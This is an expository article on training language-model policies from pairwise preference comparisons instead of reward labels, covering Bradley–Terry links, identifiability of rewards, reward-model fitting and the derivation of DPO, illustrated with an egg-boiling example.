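# Replacing reward labels with pairwise preference comparisons in policy optimisation, and when that replacement fails

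## Reward labels, pairwise comparisons and the case for swapping them

Preference optimisation trains a machine-learning system, usually a language model, on judgements about which of two outputs is better. A model that has learned to predict text does not yet give good answers reliably, so developers train it further using some signal of quality. That signal can be a number attached to each answer (a reward label) or a judgement about which of two answers is better (a pairwise comparison). Ordinary reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses numbers, but much of the work on language models has used comparisons instead. The justification is that both signals reflect the same underlying quality, so training on either should produce the same behaviour. This argument depends on a few premises, and whether they are true depends on the task and on who or what does the judging.

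### The terms, with one example

A *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible output $y$ for a prompt $x$. Here the rule is usually a language model. Suppose the prompt asks how to hard-boil an egg and, for simplicity, only three answers are possible. Answer A gives the right time and explains how to cool and peel the egg. Answer B gives only the right time. Answer C gives the wrong time, two minutes. One policy, though not a good one, is to give each answer a third of the time.

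A *reward function* $r(x,y)$ gives each output a number for how good it is. Let the rewards of A, B and C be 2, 1 and 0.

The reward function usually cannot be observed directly. A *reward label* is a number that a person, test or instrument assigns to one output, and that developers treat as a reading of the reward function. For example, a rater might give answer A a 2. If the answer explains how to boil an egg, someone could instead follow the instructions and record a 1 if the yolk has set and a 0 if it has not. This second label is a *measured reward* because it comes from checking an outcome rather than from a rater's opinion.

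A *comparison* is a rater's judgement of which of two outputs for the same prompt is better. It gives only *ordinal* information, the order of the two outputs. Reward labels also give *cardinal* information, which is how much better one output is than the other.

Real raters do not always pick the better answer, so the theory needs a rule for how often they do. The *link function* $\sigma$ is that rule. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, define a comparison as a biased coin flip: the first output wins with probability $\sigma$ of the difference in reward. One conceivable link is a step, where the rater picks the higher reward every time, however small the gap. The usual choice is the smoother *Bradley–Terry model*, which uses the logistic function:

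$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

With the egg answers, raters then choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from a positive "strength" for each item, equal to $e^r$, and items win in proportion to their strengths. The strengths of A, B and C are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so A beats B in 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72) of contests, which is again 73%.

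A *reward model* is a network that developers fit to labels or comparisons so that it can predict the reward of new outputs. They typically build it from a language model by adding a small layer that produces a single score. A reward model trained on many judgements of egg recipes might give 1.9 to a fourth answer that no rater has read.

### The objective and its solution

A policy that simply maximised reward would give answer A every time. Developers generally want something less drastic, because the reward they optimise is an estimate and a policy can find outputs where the estimate is wrong. So they subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The result is the *KL-regularised objective*:

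$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they separate, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that separation is penalised. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used the penalty for three purposes. It keeps the outputs varied and keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. In their experiments on writing style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic, which was needed because they asked raters only about style.

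For any reward function the best policy has a closed form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this with a Lagrange multiplier. There is also a shorter route. Write $r$ as $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$ and collect everything under one logarithm, and the objective for a single prompt becomes

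$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is optimal.

Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference policy gives each of the three egg answers a probability of one third. The weights are the strengths from before, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives about 67% for A, 24% for B and 9% for C. This policy has an average reward of 1.58 and a penalty of 0.27, for a score of 1.31. Always giving A raises the reward to 2 but the penalty to 1.10, for a score of 0.90, which is worse than the 1.00 the reference policy scores with no training. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.5 weakens the penalty and raises the share of A to 87%, while raising $\beta$ to 10 reduces it to 37%, barely more than the original third. If the reference policy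 gives an output zero probability, the trained policy does too, however high the output's reward.

Real language models have too many possible answers to compute the sum $Z(x)$, so training algorithms only approximate $\pi^*$. The formula still matters because it shows exactly how the reward enters the final policy.

### Why people gave up scores

Reward labels can be used directly in this objective, but good ones are hard to get. As Zhao puts it, a rater may have no idea whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is more accurate. Raters may also use the scale differently. Suppose one rater gives answer A a 9 and answer B a 7, while a stricter rater gives them 6 and 4. The two agree on the order and even on the gap, but when their labels are pooled, the first rater's B scores higher than the second rater's A. Asking each of them to choose between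 A and B removes this problem, because a rater's strictness applies to both answers and cancels out.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) say they collected comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing than when scoring. Ziegler and colleagues found the same in early experiments with text, and add that on synthetic tasks comparisons were "almost as useful" as numbers. Both papers mention the gain in consistency in passing, as something the researchers noticed while collecting data, so it is reasonable evidence but not a careful measurement of the gain's size.

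Comparisons are noisy too. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, even though they shared an understanding of the task. Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who has the rewards can reconstruct the preferences, so preferences arguably contain less information. The case for comparisons depends on training not needing the missing information.

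Bradley and Terry published the model in 1952. In machine learning, comparisons became popular in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one option from a fixed set and sees a numerical payoff. In 2009, Yue and Joachims studied a version called the "dueling bandit", in which the learner picks two options and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the work that followed and attributes its appeal to the many applications where quality is hard or impossible to score numerically. Preference-based reinforcement learning extended the idea to sequences of actions, at first in small problems with hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues scaled it up to deep networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied it to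 GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. This approach, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to turn language models into assistants. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then showed how to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, a method known as DPO.

Numerical rewards have since returned for tasks that a program can check. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. *DéjàQ* (2026) writes this as the KL-regularised objective above with a reward of 0 or 1. The same solution applies, so each correct answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a model that was right 30% of the time should end up right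 54% of the time. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes the method as a leading way to improve models on maths and code, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible.

Open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to check, so developers still rely on preferences or on rubrics. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as lists of explicit criteria that a language model grades one by one, with the grades then combined into a single number. Some models are trained on both rule-based and preference-based rewards. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 first trained its reasoning on rule-based rewards alone, then added preference-based rewards for helpfulness and safety in a second phase. Pronesti, Miculescu and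 colleagues observe in *G3PO* (2026) that people rarely combine the two in any way more elaborate than a weighted sum. Using a weighted sum makes it fairly important to know whether the two rewards measure the same thing.

### The argument in four premises

The claim is that training on comparisons leads to the same policy as training on labels. It needs four premises:

1. One reward function lies behind both signals.
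2. Comparisons depend on that function through a known link function.
3. What comparisons reveal about the function is all the optimiser needs.
4. There are enough comparisons, of the right pairs.

In the egg example, raters pick A over B 73% of the time. If the link is logistic, A's reward exceeds B's by $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1, and the same calculation puts B one unit above C. We still cannot tell whether the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 12, 11 and 10. But the formula for the best policy gives 67%, 24% and 9% in both cases, because $Z(x)$ cancels any constant added to every reward. If reward labels measure the same function, they lead to that policy too.

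Premise 1, the *shared-reward assumption*, is stronger than what the literature on comparisons normally assumes. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, assume that a hidden reward function generates the preferences. Their method uses no labels, so they don't need to assume that labels come from the same function. Replacing labels with comparisons does require that assumption. In the example of the person cutting eggs open, answers A and B both produce a hard-boiled egg, so the measured rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and with $\beta = 1$ the best policy is about 42%, 42% and 16%. The raters' comparisons still lead to 67%, 24% and 9%. The policies differ even though nobody made a mistake, because the raters liked the advice on peeling, which doesn't affect the state of the yolk.

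Premise 2 requires the link function to be known. Wang and colleagues prove that if it is unknown, the comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined even when there are only two candidate links. Researchers also disagree about what should go into the link. In multi-step tasks, they usually assume that raters respond to the total reward within the clip they watch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) disagree in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, and propose that raters respond to how far the decisions in the clip fell short of the best available ones.

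Whether premise 3 holds depends on what the developer wants to do with the reward. The KL-regularised objective uses only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so it does not need the absolute level. A developer who wanted the model to stay silent whenever its best answer fell below a fixed standard would need the absolute level, because the model might have to behave differently when the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 than when they are 12, 11 and 10.

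Only premise 4 can be partly fixed by paying for more comparisons. A hundred comparisons of A with B would typically place the reward gap between 0.8 and 1.2, and more would narrow that range. But if raters never see answer C, no number of comparisons between A and B will determine its reward. Training makes this problem worse because the policy drifts away from the model whose outputs the raters compared. For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues tried collecting new comparisons of the policy's outputs as it changed. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. On the simpler style tasks, the new comparisons made little difference.

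## What comparisons reveal about a reward function, and what an optimiser needs

In the egg example, comparisons could not separate rewards of 2, 1 and 0 from rewards of 12, 11 and 10, but this did no harm because both lead to the same policy. Premise 3 requires that whatever comparisons leave open about the reward function makes no difference to the optimiser. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to check this, by considering all the reward functions that would produce exactly the same data if the supply were unlimited. If they all lead to the same policy, the data source is sufficient for finding it. If any two lead to different policies, no algorithm can work out from the data which is right.

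A reward function $r$ produces data $f(r)$ and leads to a policy $g(r)$. The data source is sufficient when $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$ implies $g(r_1) = g(r_2)$ for every pair of reward functions. Sufficiency depends on $g$ as well as $f$, so a source can be sufficient for one optimiser but not for another.

### Bradley–Terry comparisons and the KL-regularised objective

Suppose we add an amount $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to prompt $x$. The choice probabilities and the best policy both stay the same:

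$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y)+c(x))/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y')+c(x))/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

In the first line, $c(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. In the second, it becomes a factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$ that multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels there too. Zhao points out that $c(x)$ can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model can therefore score every answer about eggs 10 points too high and every answer about tax law 3 points too low without changing its fit to the comparisons or the policy.

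To pass the test, comparisons must also determine everything else about the reward. They do, because inverting the logistic link converts any choice probability $p$ into a reward gap, $\log(p/(1-p))$, as with the egg answers. Any other reward function that fits the same probabilities has the same gaps, so it can differ only by a constant.

The percentages also allow a small check on the model, since the gap from A to C must equal the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. If raters had chosen A over C only 80% of the time, that gap would be 1.4 instead of 2, and no reward function would fit all three percentages under a logistic link.

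### Tasks with many steps

Skalse and colleagues study tasks where an agent moves from state to state, earns a reward on each transition and tries to maximise its *return*, the sum of its rewards with later ones discounted. In such tasks, adding a constant is harmless, and so is adding a reward when the agent enters a state and subtracting it, adjusted for the discount, when the agent leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this second change, called *potential shaping*, never affects which policies are optimal. Changing the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach doesn't affect this either.

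The table gives the results for six kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of each. A trajectory is a whole episode, and a clip is any piece of one. "Noisy" means Boltzmann noise, which is the Bradley–Terry rule applied to returns, where the amount of noise is known.

| Data | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact returns of trajectories (Theorem 3.7) | The return of every trajectory | Shaping that adds nothing at the start; unreachable transitions |
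| Noisy comparisons of clips (3.8) | The reward of every possible transition | Impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories (3.9) | The gaps between returns | A constant added to every return; shaping; unreachable transitions |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips (3.10) | The order of the clips | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything but their order and which ones are zero; impossible transitions |
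| Noiseless comparisons of trajectories (3.11) | The order of the trajectories | At least the scale, a constant, shaping and unreachable transitions |
| Preferences over lotteries of trajectories (3.12) | The ratios between gaps in return | The scale, a constant, shaping and unreachable transitions |

Noisy comparisons of clips reveal the most about the reward function, even more than exact scores for whole episodes, because the theorem allows comparisons between a single step and an empty clip. The empty clip has a return of zero, so how often raters choose the step determines its reward. A language model judged once per answer is closer to the whole-trajectory case. Its raters only compare answers to the same prompt, which leaves a separate unknown constant in the reward for each prompt. These constants are harmless for the reason given above.

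### Why noisy raters reveal more than perfect ones

A rater who never makes a mistake picks A over B, B over C and A over C whether their rewards are 2, 1 and 0 or 5, 1 and 0. A Bradley–Terry rater would pick A over B 73% of the time with the first set of rewards and 98% of the time with the second. Each judgement is ordinal, but mistakes are more common when two answers are close in reward, so the mistake rate over many judgements carries cardinal information about how close they are.

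This works only if mistakes depend on the gap in the way the model assumes. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise lack this property. If a rater misclicks 10% of the time, the better answer wins 90% of the time, whatever the gap, so the percentages show only the order. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, add that Bradley–Terry noise is mostly impossible to verify, and they doubt that noise is informative for reasoning tasks in particular.

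### What a ranking cannot settle

Some optimisers need only the ranking. For example, a developer who generates ten answers and keeps the best one doesn't use the gaps between rewards. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue for this reason in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. A correct ranking is not enough for the KL-regularised objective, because its optimal policy also depends on the gaps. With $\beta = 1$ and the uniform reference policy from before, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give answer A 67% of the probability, while rewards of 5, 1 and 0 give it 98%.

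Dropping the KL penalty helps only if the optimiser can pick its outcomes directly. Suppose a model can answer the egg question from memory, which always produces answer B, or look it up on an unreliable website, which produces answer A with probability 0.4 and answer C with probability 0.6. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, looking it up earns 0.8 on average and memory earns 1, so memory is better. If the rewards are 5, 1 and 0, looking it up earns 2 on average and is better. Both sets of rewards rank A above B and B above C, so a perfect rater's comparisons of the answers can't show which action is better.

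The risky action is better if B is less than 40% of the way from C to A. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 put B at 50%, and rewards of 5, 1 and 0 put it at 20%. One could find B's position by asking raters whether they would rather have B for certain or a 40% chance of A and otherwise C, then varying the chance until they are indifferent. The chance of A at that point is B's position. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility, and it is why preferences over gambles determine the ratios between reward gaps. They do not determine the scale, because doubling every reward changes no choice between gambles, although it does change the KL-regularised policy for a given $\beta$.

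Language models can face gambles like this even when every answer has a definite reward. As Zhao and colleagues argue, a model often cannot predict which questions will be hard, so it must use a general strategy. One such strategy is backtracking, where the model rechecks and revises its reasoning. Suppose backtracking makes the answer one point worse on nine of ten questions, because it is longer, and 20 points better on the tenth, because it catches an error. Backtracking then gains 11 points in total but loses nine of the ten comparisons.

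Zhao and colleagues prove that for any pretrained model and any training algorithm, there is some reward function for which even unlimited noiseless comparisons leave the result short of the best achievable reward by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies the model has. This is a worst case, but they also found a bias of the kind that would cause trouble. They took 50 maths and reasoning questions, paired two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the rater. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. A few numerical scores would help a lot, because the number needed to keep the factor bounded grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. More generally, *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that ordinal data cannot settle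 trade-offs between prompts.

### Two counterexamples about the link function

Wang and colleagues' algorithm converts comparisons back into reward labels. Its guarantee assumes that the link function is known and has a minimum slope, which means that a larger reward gap always makes the higher-reward option noticeably more likely to win. They justify these assumptions with two counterexamples.

Lemma 3 concerns the slope of the link, and the egg problem with different odds illustrates it. Suppose the link is a step, so that raters always prefer outcome $s_1$ to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$. One action leads to $s_2$ for certain, and another leads to $s_1$ or $s_3$ with equal probability. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit the comparisons perfectly, and so do rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5, but the first set makes the certain action better and the second makes the gamble better.

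The logistic link always has some slope, but very little when the gap is large. By a rough calculation, it takes about 20 comparisons to tell a gap of 0 from a gap of 1, but about 1,500 to tell a gap of 5 from a gap of 6, because the winning percentage only rises from 99.3% to 99.8%. A nearly perfect rater therefore causes a milder version of the same problem.

Lemma 2 concerns a link that could be either of two functions. One is the logistic. Under the other, the winning probability rises in a straight line with the gap until the gap reaches 0.3, then continues at about half the slope. Raters choose $s_1$ over $s_2$ 70% of the time, $s_2$ over $s_3$ 80% of the time and $s_1$ over $s_3$ 90.3% of the time. The logistic link explains these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and the straight-line link explains them with 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now compare $s_2$ for certain with a gamble that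 gives $s_1$ with probability 0.61 and $s_3$ with probability 0.39. The gamble is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and +0.005 under the second, while $s_2$ is worth 0 under both. The better action depends on which link is right, and the comparisons cannot show which it is. (The published proof has the two probabilities the wrong way round, which would make $s_2$ better in both cases, but the lemma is correct.)

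Neither lemma measures the loss from a wrong choice. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, criticise the test of Skalse and colleagues for the same omission, since a data source can only pass or fail it. They propose calculating each action's largest possible loss under any reward function consistent with the data, and choosing the action for which this loss is smallest. In the example for Lemma 2, the wrong action loses only about 1% of the distance between the best and worst outcomes, but in the egg gamble, a model that knows only the ranking and plays safe could lose almost 40% of that distance if B is barely better than C.

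An unknown link is also less of a problem when there are more outcomes to compare. Lemma 2 has only three outcomes, so there is only one sum of gaps to check, and both links satisfy it. If a fourth outcome loses to $s_2$ 70% of the time, the logistic link implies that $s_1$ beats it 84.5% of the time, and the straight-line link implies 85.2%, so enough comparisons would rule one of them out. Kallus (2025) proves in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* that if prompts have at least three possible answers and the gaps between answers come in a rich enough range of sizes, the comparisons determine the rewards up to a constant for each prompt and one overall scale, even when the link is unknown. The theorem assumes unlimited data, though, and distinguishing the two links in the four-outcome example would take over ten thousand comparisons of a single pair.

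Knowing the link is not always enough either. Zhao and colleagues consider a variant of the Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's strength is its reward $r$ instead of $e^r$. A reward of 2 then beats a reward of 1 in 67% of comparisons, and a reward of 20 beats a reward of 10 equally often. The comparisons therefore don't show how much is at stake in each question, and a model that must use one strategy for both questions can end up far from the best strategy.

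### The noise scale and the choice of β

Raters who follow a logistic link can still differ in reliability. Let $\tau$ be the scale of their noise, so that they choose $y_1$ with probability $\sigma\big((r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\tau\big)$. Comparisons then reveal only $r/\tau$. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the equivalent result for Gaussian noise, where multiplying all the rewards and all the noise by the same positive number leaves every choice probability unchanged. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the ambiguity by setting $\tau$ to 1 by convention.

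Suppose the true rewards of the egg answers are 2, 1 and 0, and $\tau$ is 2. Raters choose A over B 62% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. Training on these with $\beta = 1$ produces a policy that gives the answers about 51%, 31% and 19% of the time, instead of the intended 67%, 24% and 9%. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 would produce the intended policy. In general, training on the fitted rewards with weight $\beta$ is the same as training on the true rewards with weight $\tau\beta$.

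A developer who tries several values of $\beta$ and keeps the one that works best will correct for $\tau$ without knowing its value. Kallus instead fixes the divergence allowed from the reference policy and uses whatever $\beta$ achieves it. In the egg example, a divergence of 0.27 gives the intended policy for any $\tau$. The unknown scale causes problems when someone copies a value of $\beta$ from training on reward labels, which have definite units.

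The noise in comparisons can also vary. If raters are decisive about arithmetic and hesitant about poetry, the fitted reward gaps will be too large for arithmetic or too small for poetry, and no single $\beta$ will correct both. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* lets the noise differ between responses and shows that comparisons alone cannot separate it from the reward. Adding two pieces of information about each response, which the paper calls anchors, is enough to recover both the reward and the noise.

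### When raters judge each pair only once

Everything so far has relied on choice percentages, but in real datasets raters usually judge each pair once, and a single judgement doesn't give a percentage. Sun and colleagues note that a typical dataset has $N$ answers and $N/2$ comparisons, while estimating $N$ separate scores takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons. A chatbot leaderboard they discuss has used 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 models.

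According to *ResponseRank* (2025), estimating separate Bradley–Terry scores also requires a chain of wins from every item to every other. Isolated pairs fail this condition. If A beats B once and neither appears again, the best-fitting gap between their scores is infinite. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) shows that DPO on such pairs pushes the probability of the losing answer to zero, however large $\beta$ is, if the policy has a separate parameter for each answer.

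A reward model calculates scores from features of the text rather than estimating a separate score for each answer, so similar pairs act as repeats of one another. Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of recipes once each, and the recipes in each pair differ only in that one includes advice on peeling. If the recipe with the advice wins 730 times, a model with a single parameter for peeling advice will set it to $\log(730/270)$, or about 1. This is the same gap that repeated comparisons of A and B gave.

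Sun and colleagues prove a version of this for neural networks that take embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) as input. The network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the data grows, provided that the true reward is a smooth enough function of the embedding and training gets close to the best possible fit. The guarantee is weak for large embeddings. Ignoring logarithms, the error bound shrinks like $n^{-s/(s+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $s$ measures smoothness and $d$ is the number of embedding dimensions. With $s = 10$ and $d = 1{,}000$, doubling the data lowers the bound by less than 1%. Reward models learn much faster in practice, probably because preferences depend mostly on a few features.

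Pooling also works only across similar pairs. *ResponseRank* notes that a dataset comparing poems only with poems and programs only with programs gives no basis for comparing a poem with a program. The KL-regularised objective does not involve that comparison, but a developer would need it to use the scores to decide which prompts the model handles badly.

### Using the reward in a changed environment

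Developers sometimes learn a reward function in one environment and use it in another, for example when they move a robot from a simulator to the real world. The reward functions that fit the training data must then lead to the same policy in the new environment too. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that this requirement fails for any data that depends only on the expected return of each action. Demonstrations are an example, since an expert chooses actions by their expected return.

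Suppose a robot's jump succeeds half the time in the simulator, and the true reward is 2 for landing and 0 for falling. The average is 1. Rewards of −8 for landing and 10 for falling also average 1, so an expert would behave identically under both. If the real robot succeeds 90% of the time, the jump is worth 1.8 under the true rewards and −6.2 under the others. Other pairs of rewards that average 1 in the simulator could give the real jump any value. The theorem shows that the same is true of every action whose outcome probabilities change. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore describes the learned reward as "essentially unconstrained in the deployment environment".

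The argument requires a reward that depends on what happens after the action, not only on the state and the action. Demonstrations from a second environment can also help. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that experts in two suitably different environments can identify the reward up to a constant. But in practice one can only find a reward for which the experts are approximately optimal, and the paper gives an example where a policy optimised for such a reward performs very badly in a third environment.

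Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid the problem with the jump, because raters see how each attempt turned out. They would mostly prefer a landing to a fall, which rules out the rewards of −8 and 10. But comparisons don't determine the reward of anything that cannot happen in the training environment. If the simulator has no stairs, no rater sees the robot fall down them, and the reward model's score for such a fall depends on how the network happens to generalise.

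## From comparisons to a policy: rebuilding the reward or training directly

Even when comparisons determine the best policy, developers have to compute it from a finite number of them. They can estimate the reward function from the comparisons and then run ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimate, or they can train the policy on the comparisons directly. With unlimited data and flexible enough networks, both methods produce the same $\pi^*$. In practice they often don't, so two teams using different methods can get different policies from the same comparisons, even if nothing is wrong with the data.

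### Fitting a reward model and maximising it

Suppose raters chose an answer $y_w$ over an answer $y_l$. A reward model with adjustable weights $\phi$ gives each answer a score, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference in scores into a probability for that choice. Maximum likelihood picks the weights that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

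If answer A beats answer B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the loss is smallest when A's reward exceeds B's by about 1. A larger gap would fit A's 73 wins better but B's 27 wins worse.

The developers then treat the scores as reward labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the score. On average, this term equals the penalty in the KL-regularised objective. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so the program cannot directly calculate how a small change in the policy's weights would change the score. Instead, it makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which also tries to keep each update small. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO keeps four large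 networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a "critic" that predicts the expected score.

This route relies on premise 2 because the link function is part of the loss, and on premise 4 because the policy will write answers unlike any that the raters compared. The reward model can fit poorly even in simple tasks. An, Lee and colleagues (*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, 2023) plotted predicted rewards against true ones for Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, and found that the reward model had missed much of the true reward's structure. They suspect that raters look at only part of a clip, while the reward model assumes that every moment counts.

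### Turning comparisons into labels on demand

A reward model has to be accurate wherever the policy might go, and before training nobody knows where that is. Wang and colleagues argue that without good existing data, gathering suitable comparisons in advance is at least as hard as reinforcement learning itself. Their Preference-to-Reward interface leaves the exploring to the reinforcement learning algorithm. It sits between that algorithm and the rater, and works as follows:

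1. List every reward function that might be the true one. Run a random policy once and keep the result as a fixed trajectory $\tau_0$.
2. When the algorithm asks for the label of a trajectory $\tau$, check how far the listed functions disagree about $r(\tau) - r(\tau_0)$. If they agree to within a small tolerance, return the value that any one of them gives.
3. Otherwise, ask the rater to compare $\tau$ with $\tau_0$ a set number of times. Find the gap at which the link function best matches the share of comparisons that $\tau$ won, and return that gap as the label.
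4. Remove every function from the list that fits the labels from step 3 too badly.

In the egg example, let B be the fixed answer, and suppose we know that the reward depends only on whether an answer gives the right cooking time and whether it includes advice on peeling. A beats B 73% of the time, so the advice is worth about 1 point. C loses to B 73% of the time, so the right time is also worth about 1 point. The algorithm then tries answer D, which gives the wrong time but includes the advice. Every reward function still on the list gives D about the same reward as B, so the interface returns a label of 0 without asking anyone. All the labels are 1 point below the true rewards, because B's own reward is 1, but this does no harm because the difference is the same for every answer.

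Theorem 4 of the paper gives the cost. Suppose that the true reward function is on the list, that the link is known and has a slope of at least $\alpha$, and that the algorithm can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best one even if every label is wrong by up to $g(\epsilon)$. With the interface, the algorithm then needs exactly as many samples from the environment as it would with real labels. It also needs a number of comparisons that, ignoring logarithms, is at most on the order of

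$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\epsilon)^2}$$

Here $d$ is the *eluder dimension* of the list, roughly how many times a new trajectory can be surprising before the reward function is determined. A flatter link function increases the number of comparisons needed, through $\alpha$.

The bound depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the algorithm trains, but it can still be large. For a task with 100 state-action pairs and episodes of 10 steps, the paper's formulas give about $10^5/\epsilon^2$ episodes and $10^6/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms, or at least ten times as many comparisons as episodes. Wang and colleagues attribute some of these comparisons to treating the learning algorithm as a black box. When they rebuilt one algorithm to use comparisons internally, the dependence on the reward's complexity fell from cubic to linear.

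The interface would also be awkward to use on a language model. It needs many independent judgements of the same pair, while real datasets usually have one. For a large neural network, there is also no practical way to compute exactly how far all the plausible reward functions disagree. The theorem is mainly valuable for proving that premises 1 and 2 are strong enough to make almost any reward-based algorithm work with comparisons.

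*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) had already proved a similar result for bandit problems. It assumes a linear link, under which an option with reward $v$ beats one with reward $u$ with probability $(1+v-u)/2$. Its algorithm, Doubler, lets an ordinary bandit algorithm choose one side of each duel and draws the other side from a fixed pool of options. The bandit algorithm receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Because the link is linear, an option's average outcome is half its reward plus a constant, so Doubler doesn't need to invert the link. After each round, Doubler replaces the pool with the options the bandit algorithm has just played and makes the next round twice as long.

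*Regret* is the total reward lost by not always playing the best option. If the ordinary algorithm's regret after $T$ steps is $c\log T$, Doubler's is at most $c\log^2 T$. A second algorithm from Ailon and colleagues removes the extra $\log T$ factor when the set of options is finite. A third, Sparring, uses a separate bandit algorithm for each side of the duel. It did best in their experiments, but they could only conjecture a regret bound for it.

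### Deriving DPO

To do without a reward model, Rafailov and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

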